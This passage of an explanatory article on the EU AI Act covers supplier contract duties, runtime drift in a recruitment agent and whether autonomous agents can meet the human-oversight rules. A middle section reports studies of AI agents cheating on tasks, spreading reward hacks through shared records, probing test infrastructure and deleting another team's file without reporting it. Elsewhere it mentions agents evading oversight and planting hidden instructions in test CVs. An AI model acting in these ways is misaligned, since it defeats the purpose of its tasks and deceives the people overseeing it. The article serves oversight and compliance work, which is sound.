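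This is more workable, but it depends on every contract in the chain. If the software company reaches the model through a cloud host, and the host's contract gives it no right to failure reports, the host has none to pass on. Article 25(4) barely addresses agreements further up the chain, and Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to cover them.

Under Article 53, the model provider must give its documentation to any company that intends to build the model into a system, even if the two have no contract. The software company can therefore send questions about the model directly to the contact point that signatories of the Code must publish. It can still ask the host for logs, access and notice of changes.

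Tools found at runtime are harder to cover with a written agreement. Suppose the recruitment agent finds an unfamiliar university in a CV and looks it up through a public web service. The operator of that service may not know that it is contributing to a hiring decision, and a written agreement can't be made in the second before the answer arrives. Such services are often free to use but typically not open source, so the exception in Article 25(4) doesn't cover them. Schnurr leaves open whether they should be exempt and would in effect exclude them by requiring a direct contract.

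The software company can restrict the agent to a fixed list of tools and make agreements with their suppliers before launch, without waiting for an answer to this. If a university isn't in an approved database, the agent can pass the question to the recruiter. This makes the agent less flexible, but an overseer can hardly know the limits of a system whose parts change from one application to the next.

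### Would suppliers withdraw?

Schnurr's main worry is that suppliers may stop offering their products for high-risk systems if the duties seem uncertain or excessive. Schnurr mentions medical treatment as an area where society could lose a great deal as a result. Schnurr also warns that a supplier with many customers could receive so many speculative questions that its answers to legitimate ones are delayed.

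Suppose the software company spends €40,000 a year on the model and the model provider keeps €8,000 of that as profit. If the provider's specialists spend 40 hours answering the company's questions at €150 an hour, the cost is €6,000, or three-quarters of the profit. Publishing answers to the common questions might cut that to five hours, or €750.

The concern is plausible, but the paper gives no example of a supplier that has withdrawn. Some withdrawals would be desirable, because a model whose provider won't disclose known failures is a poor basis for a hiring tool, even if it is the most capable on the market.

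The paper belongs to the same CERRE series as Schnurr's work on substantial modification, and the same companies, including Microsoft, provided support or input. CERRE discussed the drafts with its corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society, and Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the content. Microsoft supplies both models and finished assistants, so it would benefit from a narrow reading of suppliers' duties. But the paper also makes points that suppliers won't like, for example that the parties can't waive Article 25(4) once it applies.

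### Templates and guidance

Schnurr wants the AI Office to explain what each high-risk duty requires from suppliers, with real examples and the same approach in every member state. The Commission has planned similar guidance. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) lists responsibilities along the value chain among the topics, and Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) confirmed in January that the AI Office was drafting several guidelines. The Commission does not appear to have published the value-chain guidelines as of early December 2026.

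The AI Office does not appear to have published model contract terms. It isn't required to, since Article 25(4) says that it "may" develop voluntary terms, and the European Commission's *Recital 90* page says that it "could". The 2026 amendment added AI models to the first part of Article 25(4) but not to the sentence on model contract terms, which still refers only to tools, services, components and processes. The AI Office could probably cover AI models by treating them as components.

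Other templates are only partly suitable. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document for public bodies that buy AI, and doesn't represent the Commission's official position. It suits a city council buying the recruitment agent better than a software company negotiating with a model provider. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends the clauses to private organisations too. But in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells finds the accompanying commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into a complete contract.

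*EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (October 2024), from SCL, a British association for technology law, has separate clauses on human oversight, logs and corrective action. The clauses are a useful starting point, but they predate the 2026 changes, which the software company would have to add itself.

### Clauses worth asking for

Schnurr's test of what a system provider can't reasonably find out for itself is a good way to decide which information to insist on. The software company can measure the model's accuracy on German CVs, so it can drop its request for that figure. It has more reason to insist on notice of next month's changes to the safety filter, which it can't find out for itself.

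| Subject | What the software company should ask for |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Written confirmation that the contract covers a high-risk recruitment agent |
| Known failures | A list for each snapshot, with the tests that revealed them |
| Changes | Notice before changes to the model, its filters or its default settings, and a period in which both versions run |
| Testing | Early access to new snapshots, enough capacity, and permission to test attacks |
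| Reasoning text | The full text, or a clear statement that it is a summary, and the right to store it |
| Logs | Records of blocked requests, errors and tool calls on the model provider's servers |
| Incidents | Prompt warning of serious faults, including those found by other customers |
| Stopping | A way to cancel running requests and clear abandoned sessions, and notice before suspension where possible |
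| Onward disclosure | The right to tell employers, overseers and authorities what they need to know |
| Questions | A named contact and an answer within 14 days |
| Failure to supply | A right to leave, a refund, and continued access to the old snapshot while the company finds a replacement |

The clause on testing should give the company enough capacity and written permission to run its tests. The test programme described earlier needs about 600 calls for the representative sample, 2,000 for 1,000 pairs of applications and 2,000 for the repeated runs. If each of the 20 steps in 300 complete runs needs one call, that adds 6,000, bringing the total to about 10,600. To finish in five days, the company needs room for more than 2,000 extra calls a day without slowing down its customers' agents. The tests also include CVs with hidden instructions, which the model provider's automatic checks might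 flag as an attack, so without written permission the company could lose its account.

The clause on incidents should also require the software company to report faults that seem to come from the model, because Schnurr recommends that information flow upstream as well. The paper distinguishes between information that a supplier sends unprompted and information that a customer requests. The model provider should report changes and incidents unprompted, because the software company can't ask about an event it doesn't know about.

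A small vendor is unlikely to get all of this. Large model providers publish standard policies and have little reason to negotiate with one customer among thousands. Schnurr accepts that unequal power may prevent the parties from settling everything by contract, and that cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most. The paper suggests that guidance or other mechanisms may be needed. Vendors could also negotiate together, for example through a trade association, because most of them need the same answers.

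### If the model provider refuses

If the model provider refuses, the software company must still meet its obligations under Article 14. If the missing item is part of the documentation required under Article 53, the company can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, but it is unlikely to get an answer before the next update.

The company can work around some refusals. If the model provider won't announce changes to its filters, the nightly test on 50 invented applications may still reveal them. If it won't release the reasoning text, the recruiter can use the changed-fact test. A refusal to put anything in writing is more serious, because the company then can't comply with Article 25(4) from December 2027, however well it tests.

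The company can look for another supplier, but it would then need new tests and probably a new conformity assessment. It should therefore ask for the clauses before it builds the product, when it can still compare offers.

A company that uses an open-weight model does not need many of the clauses, because it controls the version, the logs and the stop function, and nobody can suspend its account. But it may receive no documentation if the model falls under the open-source exception, and it has to find the model's failures through testing or published research. This is often a good trade-off for a company with its own engineers.

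A narrower purpose reduces the number of facts the company needs. An agent that ranks applicants for office jobs in two languages and never sends an email is still high-risk, but the company has fewer failures to explain, and a recruiter sees the ranking before any mistake can reach an applicant. If the company sells only a tool that schedules interviews, the Commission's examples suggest that the tool isn't high-risk, in which case Article 25(4) wouldn't apply.

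If none of these options works, the company shouldn't sell the agent.

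## Whether highly autonomous agents can meet the duties at all

The recruitment agent's behaviour can change without a new release of the model or the software, because the agent saves notes, reads new documents and may find new ways to combine its tools. This is known as runtime drift. Even a model provider that answers all of the software company's questions can't tell it what the agent will have picked up after six months with one employer. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues concluded that runtime drift prevents some high-risk agents from complying with the Act at all.

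### Three ways an agent changes in use

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms because the rule on substantial modification in Article 3(23) treats them differently.

Planned adaptation does not change the model's weights. The agent picks a tool from a documented list, uses something it read earlier in the same session, or retrieves the employer's hiring criteria. This behaviour is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it in the conformity assessment. Continued training, such as monthly fine-tuning by the software company on recruiters' corrections, changes the weights and may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it.

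Runtime drift is the hardest case. It includes tool use that the provider never anticipated, memory that gradually shifts the agent's behaviour, tasks beyond the documented ones, and strategies for avoiding oversight. Suppose that over one spring a hiring agent saves 40 accurate notes such as "this employer turned down the last three applicants from temp agencies". By June it marks down everyone who has worked for a temp agency, although neither the software company nor the employer decided that it should.

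The same memory function also stores notes such as "this employer prefers morning interviews", which are planned adaptation. Whether an adaptation counts as planned depends on whether the provider tested how such notes affect the agent's behaviour, and therefore depends heavily on how thorough the original assessment was.

### The non-compliance argument

The reasoning of Nannini and colleagues comes down to five steps:

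1. A provider may sell a high-risk system only if it can show that the system meets the Act's requirements and continues to meet them in use.
2. To show this, the provider must know that the system's behaviour stays within what the conformity assessment covered.
3. A provider that can't trace drift can't know this.
4. A high-risk agent with untraceable drift therefore fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.
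5. These requirements already bind, so nobody may put such an agent on the EU market now.

The conclusion covers only agents whose drift is untraceable. But according to a footnote in the paper, the methods needed to evaluate drift in multi-agent systems have not yet been published, so providers can't acquire them. Together with the argument above, that would exclude nearly every high-risk multi-agent system.

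### Bounded behaviour or proportionate control

The Act gives some support to the second step. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and Article 72 requires providers to collect data to evaluate whether those systems continue to comply.

However, the Act clearly provides for systems that change after deployment. Its definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness after deployment, and Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later ones. Lawmakers would probably not have written that rule if they had wanted behaviour to stay fixed. Nannini and colleagues also accept that the human intervention Article 14 requires depends on the remaining risk.

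The step is therefore too strong if it means that the agent may never leave the tested range. An agent that starts to write friendlier invitations has left it harmlessly. A weaker version holds, because the provider must be able to detect, in time to act, changes that would breach the requirements. Proportionality affects how small a change the provider has to notice and how quickly, but it doesn't help a provider that would notice nothing. In hiring, even a modest shift in who gets rejected is serious.

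The concept of modification is also a problem, because EU product law assumes that a product changes at an identifiable moment, such as a software update. It is impossible to say which of the 40 notes modified the agent. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The provider can reduce the mismatch by setting thresholds in advance and treating the crossing of any threshold as the change that needs assessing.

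### Making drift traceable

As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues propose saving versions of the agent's state, including its tool list, memory and rules, at set intervals. The provider then compares the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline and reassesses the agent if the difference exceeds a threshold.

For the recruitment agent, much of this is ordinary engineering. The software company saves the agent's memory every night. If scores shift, it runs its 50 invented applications twice, once with the current memory and once with the memory from the original assessment. If only the current memory lowers the scores, the notes in it are the cause, and the company can remove half of them at a time until it finds the ones responsible. A hosted model's answers vary, so a rerun can't reproduce an individual decision exactly, but it can show a change in the average score.

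The comparison has to be with the original baseline. Suppose drift lowers every score by 0.1 points a night, and the score of an unchanged CV varies between calls with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of 50 test scores then has a standard error of:

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.28$$

If the software compares each night with the night before, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 points. An alarm set at three standard errors goes off only at a drop of 1.2 points, so a nightly drop of 0.1 points will almost never trigger it, however long the drift continues. If the software instead compares each night with a precisely measured baseline, the alarm goes off at a drop of 0.85 points, and the drift will usually trigger it within nine nights. By then the agent has processed 3,600 applications, which is a good reason to hold rejections as well.

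Invented applications reveal drift only if it affects characteristics that those applications include. If none of the 50 invented applicants has worked for a temp agency, their scores will stay the same even if real applicants who have done so lose points. Somebody therefore has to read the new notes too, which is easy with 40 notes but unworkable with 40,000.

A fixed tool list prevents the agent from acquiring new tools, but the agent can still combine its existing tools in new ways. An agent allowed to search the mailbox and score CVs might begin to look up an applicant's old complaint before scoring their CV. The orchestration software can flag any sequence of tool calls that never occurred in testing, although many flagged sequences will be harmless.

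Limiting memory is more reliable. The company can reset the agent to its assessed state before every run and score each application in a new session, so that neither last month's notes nor the previous applicant affects the result. Interview preferences can stay in a separate store that the scoring step never reads. In February 2026 guidance described by Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority asks for similar limits on privacy grounds, with memory separated by purpose and user, strict retention periods and a way to erase personal data. However, deleting an applicant's data from an old saved version may make an exact rerun impossible.

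The third step holds for untraceable drift, but a recruitment agent's drift may be traceable. Drift is much harder to trace in a group of agents that write to a shared memory. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured drift in such groups with an "Agent Stability Index". Rath found that the decline was measurable but nonlinear, and that current monitoring isn't designed to detect it. Real drift may therefore be harder to catch than the steady 0.1 points a night in the example.

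### Whether the requirements already bind

The fifth step is wrong for recruitment. Nannini and colleagues call their conclusion "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". The Act was in force when they wrote, but its high-risk requirements did not apply yet, and for recruitment they now start only in December 2027. Nannini and colleagues are more careful in their methods section, where they write that the requirements bind systems marketed "after the applicable dates".

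The software company can therefore sell a drifting agent today without breaching Article 14. It might keep that freedom for copies sold before December 2027, since older systems come under the rules only when their design changes significantly. The Act doesn't settle whether a change in behaviour caused by an agent's memory alone counts as a significant design change. If this happened in 2028, the company could say that nobody touched the design, while an authority could answer that the memory function is part of the design and that its effects count.

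Autonomous agents are already subject to laws other than the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the rules that apply to a recruitment agent. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

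### How often agents depart from their task

Drift would matter less if agents reliably followed their instructions. Most available measurements concern cheating, where an agent passes a check or reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents to measure how cheating changes with what agents see. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

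The effect also carried over to new tasks. When agents were given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. This is close to runtime drift, because earlier exposure was enough to change what the agents did. If one copy of the recruitment agent marks unreadable scans as "reviewed" in a shared memory, others may copy it, and correcting the result without deleting the record may not stop them. The percentages don't transfer to hiring, which usually has no visible test to pass.

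The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A recruitment agent might similarly clear a backlog by rejecting every application it can't open.

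The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters. Small gaps mean much less, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats are less informative than new scenarios would be. The average can't be used to predict a rate for hiring, because an agent can take a shortcut only where one exists, and nobody has counted how many shortcuts a recruitment agent encounters. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

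Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as any action that falls outside a task's scope or that the rules prohibit. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also says that training techniques, not just a model's ability, substantially shape this behaviour. A more capable successor could therefore cheat more or less than the model it replaces.

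Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but does not reliably prevent it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, the strictest of which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under the stricter wording, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. These tasks reward breaking into systems, so cheating may well be easier to prevent in hiring. The study still supports the view of Nannini and colleagues that oversight has to work as an external constraint. They point out that a model may have learned to evade supervision from its training text, or from reinforcement learning that rewarded evasion.

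The software company can test its own agent for cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that detecting cheating usually depends on people or language models reading the runs, and that both can be unreliable. Its method is to build a shortcut into the task and have software detect when the agent takes it. For the recruitment agent, the company could add a "mark as reviewed" function that also works on unopened files, then use the log to count how often the agent marks a CV as reviewed without opening it.

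Reports from daily use are harder to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, and an automated classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't show how often such incidents occur because the number of successful runs is unknown.

### Is the Act suited to agents?

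The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published a report on agents under the Act in June 2025. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about this work, Staes-Polet says the report matches governance measures to the Act's articles. It spreads responsibility along the value chain but emphasises model providers, because they have the most expertise and resources. That emphasis is sensible for safety in general, but Article 14 doesn't bind model providers, so for oversight it mostly means better information.

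The report also predicted that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", a passage quoted by Nannini and colleagues. The draft standard on human oversight, published more than a year later, has some headings that suit agents, but the doubt remains reasonable until the final text shows how a provider should deal with drift.

Two Future Society researchers, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), have since become more critical. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, they argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They say it treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when control of an agent depends more on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and logging. They add that its robustness rules overlook objectives that shift gradually, and that an agent whose actions can't be undone may have no clear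 safe state. They want the standards to explain how autonomous agents can meet the oversight duties, ideally before those duties apply.

Their criticism of relying on human attention is persuasive, because tired reviewers rarely refuse a dangerous command. Their point about safe states is weaker for recruitment, where a provider can define a safe state even though it can't recall a delivered email. In *Regulating AI Agents*, they and Noam Kolt also object that an emergency stop works only if somebody can specify the triggering events in advance. That is true of automatic stops, but a recruiter can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw.

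The same paper makes the more practical objection that the provider must specify oversight measures, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put complex ones into practice. The objection may be too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. Still, a provider is safer if it builds the important controls into the software.

The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, but that leaves open how a provider can show that a particular agent complies. The Commission has invited tenders for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, and may develop further strategies if necessary.

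A different objection is that the purpose of an agent is to reduce human involvement. The law firm Steptoe sees autonomy as the source of both the opportunities and the risks, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can be costly enough to undermine an agent's core value. One could therefore argue that Article 14 should accept automated supervision where it works better than a person. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, which is good evidence for this argument.

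The Act's current text doesn't let automated checks count as human oversight, because it requires oversight by natural persons, but lawmakers could change it. A sensible amendment might let a provider replace human checks on routine actions with automated ones that have performed better in tests. Replacing human checks on decisions to reject people would be harder to justify, because dangerous commands are a much clearer target for a classifier than unfair judgements about people.

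### Three versions of the recruitment agent

Drift and autonomy are separate problems. A tool that only ranks applicants can drift badly if it learns from every recruiter's choice, while an agent that sends its own emails may hardly drift if it starts each night from the same state. The versions below therefore differ in both their memory and the actions they can take.

| | Ranking only | Acts after approval | Full autonomy |
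|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Scores and ranks applicants | Also books interviews and drafts emails; the software holds every rejection for a recruiter | Sends rejections and invitations without approval |
| Memory | Reset before each run | Reset for scoring, kept for scheduling | Kept for everything |
| Main evidence | Accuracy and bias tests; proof that recruiters read beyond the top of the list | The same tests; detection rate on the approval screen; stop drills; logs | Proof that unchecked rejections are rarely wrong, renewed as the agent changes |
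| Defensible under Article 14? | Yes | Yes, if recruiters catch enough errors | Probably not |

A useful first check is the "rule of 2", which the Spanish authority adopted in its guidance. As Nannini and colleagues explain, an agent shouldn't combine three things without human oversight: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking autonomous action that affects people. The fully autonomous version combines all three, because it reads strangers' CVs, uses the HR database and rejects applicants. The other two versions leave the rejection to a person.

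The ranking-only version is the easiest to defend if recruiters really make the decision. If they never open anything below rank 50, the ranking rejects everyone else. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the recipient draws strongly on it. The provider should therefore log which applications recruiters open and include some low-ranked ones in the recruiters' daily list.

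The version with approvals can be defended if recruiters, working at their usual pace, catch most wrong rejections in the planted-error test. The scheduling memory needs only light monitoring, because a bad note there leads to an inconvenient interview time and somebody will complain.

For full autonomy, the provider would have to show that the agent does at least as well without a recruiter as with one. If 5% of proposed rejections are wrong and recruiters catch 60% of those, they miss errors in 2% of proposed rejections, so the autonomous agent would have to be wrong in no more than 2% of its rejections. If recruiters checked 600 of its rejections and found six errors, the upper limit on its error rate would be just under 2% at 95% confidence. At three minutes each, the checks would take 30 hours. If the agent's memory keeps growing, the result could soon be out of date, so the company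 would have to repeat the check regularly, and the agent would save much less work than advertised.

Even that result might not be enough, because Article 9(5) gives priority to reducing risks through design, and the software can easily hold a rejection email until a recruiter has checked it. If recruiters caught 60% of the remaining errors too, the share of wrong rejections would fall from 2% to 0.8%. The extra risk is hard to call acceptable when such a simple measure would remove more than half of it. Resetting the memory would deal with most of the drift, but the agent would still send final rejections that nobody had checked.

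The company could probably defend giving the agent more freedom over actions that do little harm. It could let the agent acknowledge applications, propose interview times and send invitations without approval, as long as the software limits their number and a recruiter can still add applicants the agent passed over.
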